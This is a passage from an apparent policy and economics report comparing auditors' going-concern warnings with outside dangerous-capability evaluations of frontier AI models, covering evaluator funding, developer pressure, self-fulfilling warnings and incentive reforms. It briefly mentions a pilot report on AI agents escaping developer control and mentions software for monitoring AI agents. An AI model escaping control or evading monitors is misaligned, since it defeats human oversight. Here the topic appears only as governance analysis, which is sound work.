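Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the evaluator loses 5 units when any one developer leaves. After a warning, the tested developer has a 30% chance of leaving, and each of the other three has a 10% chance. The expected loss is 3 units, twice what it would be if only the tested developer reacted. With the other losses from that example, the evaluator's reporting threshold rises from 25% to 40%.

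Brundage and colleagues likewise warn that evaluators may avoid or soften findings because they need good relations with developers to see future models. They describe this incentive but don't measure how often evaluators act on it. Developers take part voluntarily, except where new laws require audits.

Developers may not always mind a warning, though. A going-concern opinion is bad news for almost any company, but when an evaluator finds that a model is exceptionally good at hacking, customers also learn that it is powerful. OpenAI itself announced that Astra had reached its Critical level. An evaluator probably risks more when its finding would delay a release, contradict the developer, or show that the safeguards are weak.

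An evaluator that loses early access can still test the model after release, as any customer can. But by then it can't influence the decision to release the model, and it usually has to test with the safeguards on. It may never see a model that the developer keeps for internal use. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. Such evaluators would learn much more, but they would also lose more if the developer ended their access.

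### What evaluators disclose about money

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 developers' model reports. Developers did 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators recurred in different developers' reports, and some received funding from the developers they helped evaluate. A small number of charitable, corporate and government sources provided much of the funding. These results could miss payments that evaluators and funders don't disclose.

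METR says it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, developers give it access to their models and a significant number of free tokens. METR says it discloses conflicts of interest that it can't remove.

Free tokens are easier to replace than access to unreleased models. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it much less dependent on free computing. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer won't share it. Donors may also give partly because METR gets to see such models, so losing access could eventually reduce its donations too.

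Apollo Research has become more like a commercial audit firm. It announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, citing growing market demand for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). It also added governance rules to protect its mission and set up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. If a developer bought that software while Apollo was evaluating its models, Apollo would have much the same conflict of interest as an auditor that sells consulting to a company it audits.

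Developers' funding can also limit what an evaluator may say. Epoch AI, a research organisation, released a set of difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath in late 2024. Epoch didn't publicly acknowledge OpenAI's funding until that December, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the test. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and answers. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder. FrontierMath doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but a similar clause could prevent an evaluator from disclosing who funded a test that does.

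Epoch AI's *our funding* lists questions Epoch considers before accepting a partnership, including whether the work will be public and whether Epoch will have full editorial independence. Epoch allows exceptions to publication, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

METR at least disclosed that OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5. Brundage and colleagues say that Google DeepMind often mentions outside evaluators without naming them, and that they couldn't tell whether those evaluators were free to discuss their work.

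### When developers cut or shorten access

In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen posted pictures from the image generator Midjourney that closely resembled frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen, who opened new accounts to continue the work and lost those too. Southen was an ordinary subscriber testing for copyright problems, so the case is weak evidence of how developers treat evaluators under contract. It does show how quickly a company can cut off someone whose only access is a customer account.

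Developers can also keep an evaluator but give it less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, down from several months. The newspaper's sources blamed the race to release models, not a wish to punish critics. Still, a shorter test will probably find less, so a developer may get a milder report without dismissing anyone. The US companies that replaced their auditors late in the year may also have gained from leaving the new auditor less time.

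Outsiders are unlikely to notice either tactic. A US public company must promptly announce a change of auditor, but an AI developer can usually leave an evaluator's name out of its next model report without explanation. To repeat Lennox's test on AI developers, researchers would need to know who tested each model, what they found and which evaluators the developer kept or dropped. They would also need far more cases than the few frontier developers can provide.

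### What weakens the pressure

A developer spends money or staff time on outside testing partly because other people will believe the results. If customers and governments think an evaluator hides bad news, its approval is worth much less to the developer. A well-known evaluator can therefore sometimes refuse a bad contract. But this protection depends on people finding out when an evaluator misses a dangerous capability, and most misses would probably stay hidden for a long time.

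The shortage of evaluators also helps them, because a developer that drops METR or Apollo can't easily find a replacement with the same reputation. Each side can therefore hurt the other by leaving, though a developer with no legal duty to get outside tests is still in the stronger position.

Several developers may also agree to a test that none would accept alone. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot report, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, on the risk that AI agents might escape their developers' control. Buck Shlegeris says the report withholds the source of some facts and was deliberately written to make the companies very hard to compare. This probably made it easier for the companies to cooperate, but readers may learn of a danger without learning which company it concerns.

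Some organisations depend little on developers' cooperation. Shlegeris says that being shut out of official relationships with developers would disappoint Redwood Research but not threaten its survival. Such an organisation can criticise developers freely, but it may know less about their unreleased models. The evaluators best placed to find a danger are therefore often those with the most to lose by reporting it.

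Government evaluators have safer funding. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget at £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, compared with perhaps 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. A developer can't bankrupt the institute by refusing to work with it, and refusing could damage the developer's standing with ministers and regulators. But the institute has also relied on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. Its Astra results don't show how well it would resist pressure, because they supported the Critical rating that OpenAI had already announced.

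When the Illinois audit requirement begins in 2028, large developers will have to use outside auditors, but they will still be able to replace one they dislike, as companies can with financial auditors. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, as one way to provide access to confidential information as the law begins to require it. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts in the pilot, which would make it harder for a developer to prepare its model for them.

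## Whether a warning changes what it predicts

A going-concern opinion can help cause the failure it warns about. If lenders refuse new credit because of the warning, a company that might have survived can run out of cash. The inducement effect, which auditors often call a self-fulfilling prophecy, is the part of a predicted outcome that the published warning causes.

A going-concern opinion can make a company's failure more likely, whereas a dangerous-capability finding can make harm less likely, because a developer that believes its model is dangerous will usually add safeguards. People who judge warnings by what happens next may therefore overrate auditors and underrate AI evaluators.

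### How a warning can bring down a company

A going-concern warning can help cause the failure it predicts, most directly through loan agreements. Some loans include a covenant, a promise by the borrower, to provide audited accounts without a going-concern paragraph. If the auditor includes one, the borrower is in default even if it has never missed a payment, and the lender can usually demand early repayment. A company with $10 million in cash that owes a bank $40 million in three years may have time to recover, but it couldn't repay the loan if the bank demanded the money now.

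Menon and Williams (2016), in *Audit Report Restrictions in Debt Covenants*, found that lenders were more likely to include an audit report restriction when the borrower's credit was weak or the loan was long. These lenders were also more likely to restrict the borrower's choice of auditor, which makes opinion shopping harder. Borrowers with the covenant paid higher audit fees and were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion. Menon and Williams conclude that such covenants influence auditors, although lenders also impose them on the companies most likely to need a warning.

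The covenant is often less harsh than it sounds. According to Law360's *A Lender's Guide To Going Concern Qualifications*, loan agreements commonly make an exception when the auditor's doubt comes from a debt about to fall due or from an expected breach of a financial covenant. Without the first exception, a loan due within the year could cause the warning, and the warning would put the borrower in default on that same loan. Lenders can also waive a breach in return for a fee or better terms, and they often should, because they may recover less in bankruptcy. But many recent loans contain few other covenants, so a breach of this one may be the lender's only leverage.

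A warning can also make new loans more expensive. Chen, He and colleagues compared loans that companies took out in the year after different kinds of audit report (*The information role of audit opinions in debt contracting*, 2016). After a going-concern opinion, the interest margin was 1.07 percentage points higher on average than after a clean report. On a $50 million loan, that adds $535,000 a year. When the auditor only flagged a change in accounting method, the margin didn't rise, so lenders were evidently reading what the auditor wrote.

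Across all the modified reports in the study, lenders also made smaller loans and required collateral more often. Covenants based on accounting figures fell by 3.8% and other covenants rose by 4.2%, according to a summary of the research published by HKUST (2018), a Hong Kong university. Lenders seem to rely less on a company's accounts once its auditor has raised concerns.

Lenders would have charged some of the extra interest anyway, because companies that receive a warning are riskier borrowers. Chen and colleagues also found that the opinions gave lenders new information about credit risk. Even when that information is accurate, a lender that charges more because of it is responding to the warning, and the higher payments can push the borrower closer to failure.

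Rating agencies, suppliers and customers can add to the damage. Feldmann and Read (2013) found that Standard & Poor's tended to cut companies' ratings after going-concern opinions. A supplier that used to wait 60 days for payment may start asking for cash in advance. A company that buys $3 million of supplies a month then needs about $6 million more in cash. Customers may buy a machine from a competitor if they doubt the manufacturer will be around to repair it.

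The company may also cut its own spending. Enomoto and Asano (2025), in *The Real Effects of Going Concern Information on Investment Decisions*, studied financially distressed companies in Japan from 2010 to 2020. Japanese rules require a company to disclose serious doubts about its survival even if its managers and auditor expect the rescue plan to work. The auditor's report mentions the problem only if material uncertainty remains. Companies that disclosed such doubts underinvested compared with distressed companies that disclosed none, even when the auditor's report contained no warning.

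The result was less robust for the more serious cases, in which the auditor did include a warning. Companies with close ties to a bank cut back less, perhaps because the bank could get information privately instead of relying on the public disclosure. Spending less also saves cash, so it might help a company survive the year but make it weaker later.

### What auditors know and researchers don't

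None of this proves that going-concern opinions cause many bankruptcies. Companies that receive one fail more often than others, but auditors choose which companies to warn about, using information that outsiders lack. Suppose two retailers have identical published accounts, but one's auditor learns that its bank won't renew a crucial loan. The auditor issues a warning, and the retailer fails. A researcher comparing the two would attribute the failure to the warning, although the retailer would probably have failed without it.

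Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?*, tried to work out how much this problem matters. Their data cover 20,773 company-years of US public companies from 2000 to 2014. Auditors issued going-concern opinions in 1,535 of these, and bankruptcy followed within a year in 282 cases (18.4%). Of the 19,238 company-years without one, 240 (1.2%) were followed by bankruptcy. The failure rate after a warning is much higher than in Carson and colleagues' data, probably because the newer study could include only companies with share prices and other figures that many small companies lack.

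Companies with a warning were therefore about 15 times as likely to fail, but that figure mixes the effect of the warning with the auditor's ability to spot trouble. Researchers would normally separate the two in one of three ways:

- They could issue warnings at random, which no auditor would agree to.
- They could account for everything that affects both the warning and the failure, but some of this is in confidential documents.
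- They could find something that makes a warning more likely without otherwise affecting the company, such as an unusually cautious auditor. But companies choose their auditors, so those with cautious ones may differ in other ways.

Papakostas and colleagues concluded that none of these would work well enough, so they instead calculated how large the inducement effect would be under different assumptions about what auditors know.

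### The causal risk ratio

They wanted the causal risk ratio, which is the probability that a given company goes bankrupt if its auditor warns, divided by the probability if the auditor doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the warning has no effect, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the risk. Nobody can observe both probabilities for the same company, because its auditor either warns or doesn't.

The model represents the auditor's private information as a number, u. Positive values are bad news about the company and negative values are good news. In simplified notation, the model has three parts:

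chance of a warning = Φ(g + u)

chance of bankruptcy after a warning = Φ(b₁ + u)

chance of bankruptcy without a warning = Φ(b₀ + u)

The function Φ uses the bell curve to turn any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The scores g, b₁ and b₀ depend on what outsiders can see, such as the company's debts, cash, credit rating and share price. Because u appears in all three lines, bad private news makes both a warning and a bankruptcy more likely. The inducement effect is the difference between b₁ and b₀.

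For each kind of company, the data show how often auditors warn and the company fails, how often they warn and it survives, and how often it fails without a warning. Researchers can calculate the three scores from these frequencies only if they first assume how u varies. If auditors rarely know anything extra, the warnings themselves must account for most of the link between warnings and bankruptcy, but they may explain little of it if auditors often have powerful private information.

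The standard deviation of u measures how much auditors typically know beyond the public data. Suppose a company has a 2% risk of bankruptcy when its auditor has no private news. If the standard deviation is 0.1, fairly bad news (one standard deviation) raises the risk only to 2.5%. If it is 0.5, the risk rises to 6%, and if it is 1, to about 15%.

| Assumption about private information | Average causal risk ratio | Average rise in bankruptcy risk |
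|---|---|---|
| Very little (standard deviation 0.1) | 111 | 10.0 points |
| Moderate (0.5) | 33.9 | 4.1 points |
| Usually none, occasionally decisive (0.49) | 25.6 | 2.5 points |
| A lot (1) | 4.08 | 0.7 points |
| A lot, and mostly bad news (1.05) | 1.51 | 0.3 points |

The largest ratios come mostly from very safe companies. For Apple in 2001, the estimated ratio under the moderate assumption is 247, but the risk rises only from 0.1% to 2.4%. The rise in percentage points is easier to interpret, and it ranges from 0.3 to 10 depending on an assumption that nobody can check.

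### Blockbuster and the companies most at risk

The video-rental chain Blockbuster received a going-concern opinion from PwC in 2009. Under the moderate assumption, Papakostas and colleagues estimate that its risk of bankruptcy within a year was 2.9% without the warning and 10.7% with it. The average ratio is 4.21, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 11. (It isn't exactly 10.7 divided by 2.9, because the researchers averaged the ratio over many simulated estimates.)

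If auditors usually know nothing extra but occasionally have decisive news, the two risks are 4.0% and 6.3%. The average ratio falls to 1.64, with a range from no effect to about 4.2. The private information has almost the same standard deviation under both assumptions, so the difference comes from how it is distributed. Under the second assumption, an auditor has a 5% chance of learning something bad enough to raise a 2% risk to nearly 50%, so a warning is more likely to reflect such news.

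The second assumption seems closer to how auditing works. Most of what an auditor sees roughly agrees with the published accounts, but occasionally the auditor finds a letter from a bank refusing to extend a loan. If that assumption is right, the smaller estimate for Blockbuster is the better guess. The company did file for bankruptcy in September 2010, which the researchers count as more than a year after the warning.

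Another method calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the whole link between warnings and bankruptcy. If R is the ratio of the two risks after accounting for public information, the required strength, known as the E-value, is:

R + √(R(R − 1))

For Blockbuster, R is about 8 and the E-value is about 15.5, so to explain away the link between the warning and bankruptcy, private information would have to be associated with both by a factor of at least 15.5. Most hidden factors would be very unlikely to have associations that strong, but a bank's decision to cut off a company's credit might.

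Under the moderate assumption, the rise in risk was about 4 percentage points for the average company and about 12 for highly indebted ones, whose liabilities were at least 110% of their assets. Among less indebted companies, the rise was about 6 points for those with a Standard & Poor's credit rating and 2.5 for those without one. This pattern fits the idea that warnings do damage through loan agreements and rating cuts, and the researchers didn't build this pattern into their model.

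The 4-point average covers every company in the sample, most of which never received a warning. If the same average applied to the 1,535 companies that did, warnings would have caused about 63 of their 282 bankruptcies. If auditors have a lot of private information, the figure would be about 11.

Those extra failures make auditors look slightly more accurate than they are. The recorded miss rate in this sample is 46%, because 240 of the 522 bankrupt companies had no warning. Without the 63 induced bankruptcies, the miss rate would be 52% (240 of 459), and the share of warnings that came true would fall from 18.4% to 14.3%. Inducement on this scale couldn't account for most of the auditors' correct warnings.

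Papakostas and colleagues conclude that warnings probably cause at least some bankruptcies, because only extreme private information could rule this out. However, their model assumes that a warning never makes bankruptcy less likely, which they call uncontroversial. But a warning can push managers to raise money or sell a failing division while there is still time. A simpler model without this assumption estimated that warnings made bankruptcy less likely for some companies, which the researchers considered unreasonable. If warnings sometimes help companies survive, the estimates above are too high.

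### Studies of similar companies

Other researchers have compared companies that received a warning with similarly troubled ones that didn't. Citron and Taffler (2001) found no sign of a self-fulfilling prophecy in the UK. Carey, Geiger and O'Connell found that Australian companies often changed auditors after a first warning, but found no evidence that the warning itself made failure more likely. However, Vanstraelen's *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect* found that Belgian companies with a warning were more likely to go bankrupt than comparable companies without one.

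Even when researchers match companies on their published accounts, auditors have private information and will tend to warn about the weaker company in each pair. This should make warnings look more harmful than they are, so a study that finds no difference in failure rates is better evidence than one that finds a difference, provided the sample is large enough. If 10% of troubled companies fail without a warning and a warning raises that to 14%, researchers need about 1,000 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Matched samples are often much smaller, so the British and Australian studies rule out a large effect more convincingly than a modest one.

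The Belgian result could also be correct. Many Belgian companies are private and depend on banks and suppliers, who might react strongly to a warning because they have few other sources of information. But auditors of such companies would also know much more than outsiders, so the auditors' private information is a bigger problem for the study.

A more recent US study, *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* (Gleason, Nagle and colleagues, 2022), also found that companies with going-concern opinions were more likely to go bankrupt than matched companies in similar distress. It reports that the link became stronger around the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms of 2002 but not during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Lenders may have paid more attention to auditors after the accounting scandals. But Foster and Ward found that after the reforms, opinions also became better at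 identifying which distressed companies would fail, and this alone could have strengthened the link.

Bosman doubts that the effect is large in the Netherlands, because about 92% of companies with a going-concern opinion had not gone bankrupt three years after the date of their accounts. This limits how many bankruptcies the warnings could have caused, but they could still have doubled the bankruptcy rate, for example from 4% to 8%. Bosman's study has no comparison group that could show whether they did.

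Evidence that going-concern opinions improve default predictions doesn't show whether the opinions also help cause defaults. *Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction* (2025) found that the opinions are especially useful for predicting defaults when few analysts follow a company or their forecasts are imprecise. An auditor's private knowledge should be most valuable for such companies. But a published warning is also bigger news to their lenders, so any effect it has in causing default should be larger too.

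Warnings probably push some companies into bankruptcy, mostly heavily indebted ones whose lenders have the right to react. The evidence for a large effect on the typical company is weak.

### How the fear of causing failure changes reporting

Auditors may withhold a warning if they believe it would cause the company to fail, whether or not they are right. In Kida's survey, the auditors least willing to warn more strongly expected that a warning would contribute to the company's failure and lose them the client.

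Laboratory experiments provide better evidence about how the fear might affect auditors. Guiral and colleagues (2011) tested whether a belief in self-fulfilling warnings changes how auditors treat evidence. A related experiment, *To what extend is the going concern judgment influenced by the self-fulfilling prophecy?*, found that this belief can bias auditors' judgment. It used a standard model of how people revise an opinion as new evidence arrives, which allows for different reactions to good and bad news.

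Let S be an auditor's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the company will survive. In the model, a strong piece of bad news lowers S by αS, and a strong piece of good news raises it by β(1 − S), where α and β measure how sensitive the auditor is to each kind of news. Suppose an auditor starts at 0.6, learns that a major customer has left, and then learns that a bank has offered a new loan. With α and β both at 0.5, confidence falls to 0.30 and recovers to 0.65. An auditor who is afraid of causing a failure might have an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.6, in which case confidence falls only to 0.42 and then rises to 0.77.

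A biased auditor might therefore sincerely believe that no warning is necessary. Earlier sections treated pressure on auditors as moving the reporting threshold but not the auditor's estimate of the danger, whereas here the estimate itself changes. If AI evaluators have a similar bias, the probabilities they publish will also be biased, and so will reveal less than one might hope.

Experience may reduce auditors' fear of causing a company's failure. In an experiment with European auditors, *Can expertise mitigate auditors' unintentional biases?* found that those with more experience of the specific task had less of this fear.

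In Matsumura and colleagues' laboratory game, a warning could help cause the failure it predicted. This possibility affected auditors and clients most when the audit evidence was a poor guide to whether the company would survive. This makes sense, because an auditor with poor evidence is more likely to harm a company that would have recovered.

An auditor who cares only about being right has more reason to issue a warning if it is self-fulfilling, because it is then less likely to be a false alarm. Let p₀ be the chance that the company fails without a warning and p₁ the chance that it fails with one. Staying quiet has an expected cost of p₀Cb, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − p₁)Ca. Suppose p₀ is 40%, p₁ is 60%, a false alarm costs 1 unit (Ca) and a miss costs 1.2 (Cb). Staying quiet costs 0.48 and warning costs 0.40, so the auditor should warn. An auditor who ignored the warning's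 effect on the chance of failure would put the cost of warning at 0.60 and stay quiet.

The answer changes if the auditor also loses future fees when the client fails. If those fees are worth 1 unit, their possible loss adds 0.60 to the expected cost of warning and 0.40 to the expected cost of staying quiet. The totals become 1.00 and 0.88, so the auditor is better off staying quiet. Papakostas and colleagues use a model like the first version, where a correct warning carries no cost for the auditor. They expect lawsuits to matter more to auditors than the wish to avoid causing a bankruptcy, but note that clients may object if an auditor counts the warning's effect as a reason to give it.

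### What follows a dangerous-capability finding

After an evaluator finds a dangerous capability, the developer can block certain requests, limit who may use the model, protect it better against theft, or delay its release. All of these make it less likely that anyone will use the model to cause harm. If they work, a correct finding may look like a false alarm to people who judge it by whether a disaster followed.

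For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections as a precaution against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model crossed the capability threshold that required these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

Even without safeguards, a year in which nobody used Opus 4 to make a weapon would be weak evidence that the model was harmless. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 5% chance per year of contributing to a visible attack. After a year without one, the probability that the model is dangerous falls only to 48.7%. If safeguards cut the yearly chance of an attack to 0.5%, the probability that the model is dangerous falls only to 49.9%.

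Safeguards can also keep a false alarm from being corrected. If a developer wrongly believes that a model can help make a pathogen and blocks all questions on the subject, outside biologists can't easily show that the model's answers would have been useless. Meanwhile, the block inconveniences people doing legitimate research. Someone has to test the model without the safeguards to find out whether it needs them.

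Anthropic's November 2026 release shows one way to keep such testing possible. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, which have to apply for access. Those given access may see abilities that Fable's safeguards block for everyone else.

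Comparing the number of attacks that Mythos and Fable lead to wouldn't measure what the safeguards achieve, because Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos. A hospital laboratory is much less likely to misuse a model than a random member of the public, so Mythos could cause less harm than Fable despite its weaker safeguards. A fairer comparison would give approved testers both products and the same tasks. That would measure how much the safeguards block, but not how many criminals would have attempted attacks.

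### When a finding helps the wrong people

A published finding can also make harm more likely. Criminals can learn from it which model is worth stealing or trying to manipulate, and rival developers can learn that a certain ability is achievable. If the report explains which tools and prompts brought out the dangerous behaviour, it may also save them months of work. Nobody has measured how often any of this happens.

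A warning should have little effect when the information is already public. Criminals don't need an evaluator to tell them that a widely used model is good at hacking if its developer advertises that skill. Lenders likewise learn little from a going-concern opinion on a company whose troubles have been in the news for months. The greatest risk comes from revealing an ability that nobody else has noticed, especially in a model with weak safeguards or one that anyone can download. A developer can add filters to a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that other people already have.

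An evaluator can reduce the risk by publishing its conclusion and giving the details only to the developer and the government. But readers then have less reason to believe the conclusion, and other researchers can't easily check it. The evaluator can also delay publication until the developer has added safeguards, as security researchers often do when they find a software flaw, but this works only if the developer acts.

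### How both effects distort measured accuracy

Suppose an evaluator warns about 100 models, 60 of which really have a dangerous capability, and misses 20 other dangerous models. Its true error rates are 40% false alarms among its warnings and 25% misses among the 80 dangerous models.

Suppose an outsider grades the evaluator by whether models visibly cause harm. A dangerous model without a warning has a 30% chance of causing harm, and a harmless model never does. The table shows what the outsider would see if warnings had no effect, if they led to safeguards that cut the chance of harm to 5%, and if they attracted enough misuse to double it to 60%.

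| Effect of a warning | Harmful models with a warning | Harmful models without a warning | Warnings that look like false alarms | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 6 | 82% | 25% |
| Safeguards | 3 | 6 | 97% | 67% |
| More misuse | 36 | 6 | 64% | 14% |

Even when warnings change nothing, the outsider counts too many false alarms, because most dangerous models never cause visible harm. When warnings lead to safeguards, the evaluator looks much worse. Almost all its warnings seem mistaken, and two-thirds of the models that caused harm had no warning. But the warnings prevented 15 of the 18 cases of harm that would otherwise have followed them. When warnings attract misuse, the evaluator looks better than in either other case, although its warnings led to 18 extra cases of harm.

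The two effects can occur together and partly cancel out. If the chance of harm starts at 30% and a finding doubles the number of serious attempts at misuse, the chance would rise to 60% without safeguards. Safeguards that stop five-sixths of the attempts would reduce it to 10%. An observer who sees only the fall from 30% to 10% would underestimate how much the safeguards helped.

An evaluator that expects to be judged by visible harm has a bad incentive, because its record improves when developers ignore its warnings and gets worse when they respond well. To reward useful warnings, a funder would have to find out whether the model had the capability and how much the warning reduced the risk. The funder can use repeat tests to check for the capability without waiting for a disaster. Measuring the reduction in risk requires an estimate of what would have happened without the warning, which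 is as difficult for AI as it is for bankruptcy.

Auditors have a similar problem. When a public warning prompts a rescue, researchers count it as a false alarm because the company survived. If the auditor instead tells managers privately in January that a going-concern paragraph is likely, they may raise enough money by March to avoid it. The public record then shows a healthy company and no warning, though the auditor's doubts may have saved it.

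### The developer's decision and the outsider's finding

Anthropic itself decided to protect Claude Opus 4 and to split its November 2026 model into two products. These cases show what a developer can do when it takes a danger seriously, but they don't show that a third-party evaluator could have prompted the same response, because a developer is usually free not to act on an outsider's finding.

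Simple before-and-after comparisons can therefore overstate the effect of an outside evaluator's warnings. Suppose the evaluator correctly warns about 60 dangerous models, but the developers have already added safeguards to 48 of them because of their own tests. The warnings lead developers to add safeguards to 6 of the other 12. If safeguards reduce the chance of harm from 30% to 5%, as in the table, the developers' own tests prevent 12 cases of harm on average, and the evaluator's warnings prevent 1.5. A comparison that attributed all the safeguards to the evaluator would credit it with preventing 13.5 cases.

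The order of events can sometimes rule out an outside influence. The AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results three months after OpenAI rated Astra Critical, so their publication can't explain that decision. The results could still affect later decisions, such as how long OpenAI keeps its restrictions or what governments require of the next model.

Outside evaluators can also have an influence that their published findings don't show. A developer that knows METR or the institute will test its model may add safeguards beforehand to avoid an embarrassing report. The evaluator then finds little to warn about, and its work looks unnecessary. An outside finding matters most when the developer's own tests have missed the danger or its managers have decided to ignore it, but the developer is also most likely to dispute the finding in those cases.

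If developers recorded their planned safeguards before seeing an outside evaluator's results, and then recorded any changes, researchers could separate the evaluator's influence from what the developer would have done anyway. They still could not separate out precautions the developer took because it expected the test. No developer is known to publish such a record.

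## Arrangements that change the evaluator's incentives

Governments, funders and developers can use laws, contracts and methods of payment to change the consequences of each mistake for an evaluator. Some of these arrangements also lead to better tests, which can reduce both kinds of error.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects good-faith testers from legal claims if they meet stated conditions. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours for AI auditors and safety researchers. Testers would have to work under disclosed rules of engagement, report their findings responsibly, and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. In return, developers couldn't sue them or suspend their accounts over authorised tests. The protection wouldn't be automatic, because if a dispute arose, a tester might have to show that it had met the conditions.

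Developers can offer much of this without waiting for a law. Many companies already promise not to sue security researchers who report software flaws properly, and AI developers could make the same promise to people who test their models.

A safe harbour's effect on warnings depends on which lawsuits it blocks. The evaluator described earlier, with $10 million in assets and insurance, had expected legal costs of $200,000 from a false alarm, $100,000 from a correct warning and $200,000 from a miss. If a false alarm also does $100,000 of damage to its reputation, its reporting threshold is 75%. A safe harbour that blocks only the developer's lawsuits lowers the threshold to 33%. If it blocks victims' lawsuits too, the evaluator has no legal or financial reason to warn.

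The good-practice condition partly makes up for this. An evaluator that loses its protection when it tests carelessly has a reason to test well, whatever it then reports. But with so few established practices to follow, it couldn't be sure in advance that it was protected.

A bigger danger is a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the evaluator is liable for harm the audit was supposed to cover. This could happen if one law protected evaluators and another protected any developer whose model had passed an audit. Neither would then have a legal reason to search thoroughly for problems. Brundage and colleagues warn especially against giving developers broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

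The simplest way to avoid the gap is to protect the evaluator and leave the developer fully liable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts the second part, arguing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this argument with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A developer that expects to pay for a disaster also has more reason to want an honest evaluator.

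### Random assignment and central payment

The best evidence on changing how auditors get their work comes from pollution audits, not financial ones. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to have private auditors measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of removing that choice in a two-year experiment.

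The trial covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. The researchers put 233 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, chosen at random. In the second year, the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

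Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when about 59% did. Even if every violation they reported was real, they missed 88% of the offenders. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

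Random assignment makes this result much stronger evidence than most of what exists on financial auditors, because the two groups of plants differed only by chance. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the main results don't show how much of the effect came from how auditors were assigned, how they were paid or how their work was checked. Gujarat's auditors were also misreporting something they could have measured. An AI evaluator that honestly struggles to interpret a test has less room to improve.

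Assigning evaluators to developers removes the threat of dismissal from the cost formula. In the earlier example of an evaluator that might lose its client, the threshold falls from 60% to 10% when the developer can no longer drop the evaluator. Central payment alone would do less for AI evaluators, because many of them care more about access to unreleased models than about fees, and a developer that still controls access keeps most of its influence over them.

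Random checks add a cost to both errors, but their effect depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a false alarm costs an evaluator 5 units and a miss costs 1, so it flags a capability only if it puts the probability of danger above 83%. If checkers repeat one evaluation in five and fine the evaluator 20 units for any error, each error costs 4 more units on average, and the threshold falls only to 64%. Equal fines of any size can't push it below 50%. If a miss harms the public nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold should be 10%. To reach that by fining only misses, checkers would have to charge 220 units for each miss they find.

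The main drawback of assigning AI evaluators at random is that so few are qualified. A random draw might send a biology test to a cybersecurity firm, and a draw limited to biosecurity groups might include only two or three. Developers would also have to give an organisation they hadn't chosen access to their unreleased models, which few would accept unless the law required it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer. In the meantime, they suggest standard contract terms to prevent opinion shopping, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

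### Making insurers bear the risk

Weil objects to letting developers choose and pay their verifiers, and proposes that governments instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay the claims out of its own capital, so it has a reason to avoid misses even without pressure from a regulator or a lawsuit. It also has a reason to pay for good tests, because they help it set premiums.

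The insurer still loses from a false alarm, since a developer charged too much for a harmless model will buy from a competitor. Competition can also favour the insurer with the most optimistic estimate of the risk, because that insurer will offer the lowest price.

A limit on the policy weakens the incentive further. Suppose a developer offers $20 million for $1 billion of cover, and a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a loss at least that large. The insurer expects to make money if it thinks the model is less than 20% likely to be dangerous. If the loss would be $10 billion and the insurer had to pay all of it, the break-even point would be 2%. Insurers have much more money than a small evaluator, but the worst AI disasters could cost more than even insurers can pay.

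Insurers also usually base their prices on past claims, and there are none for an AI-assisted pandemic. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI systems than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They report that some insurers are trying to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others are starting to sell cover designed for it. If no insurer will cover a frontier model, a government that requires insurance must either stop the model or take on the risk itself.

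An insurer needn't publish what it finds. A sharp rise in a developer's premium might alert the public, but only if someone disclosed it, and even then people wouldn't know which capability had caused the rise. Weil's plan would probably do more to make developers careful than to produce public findings about dangerous capabilities.

### Inspecting the evaluators

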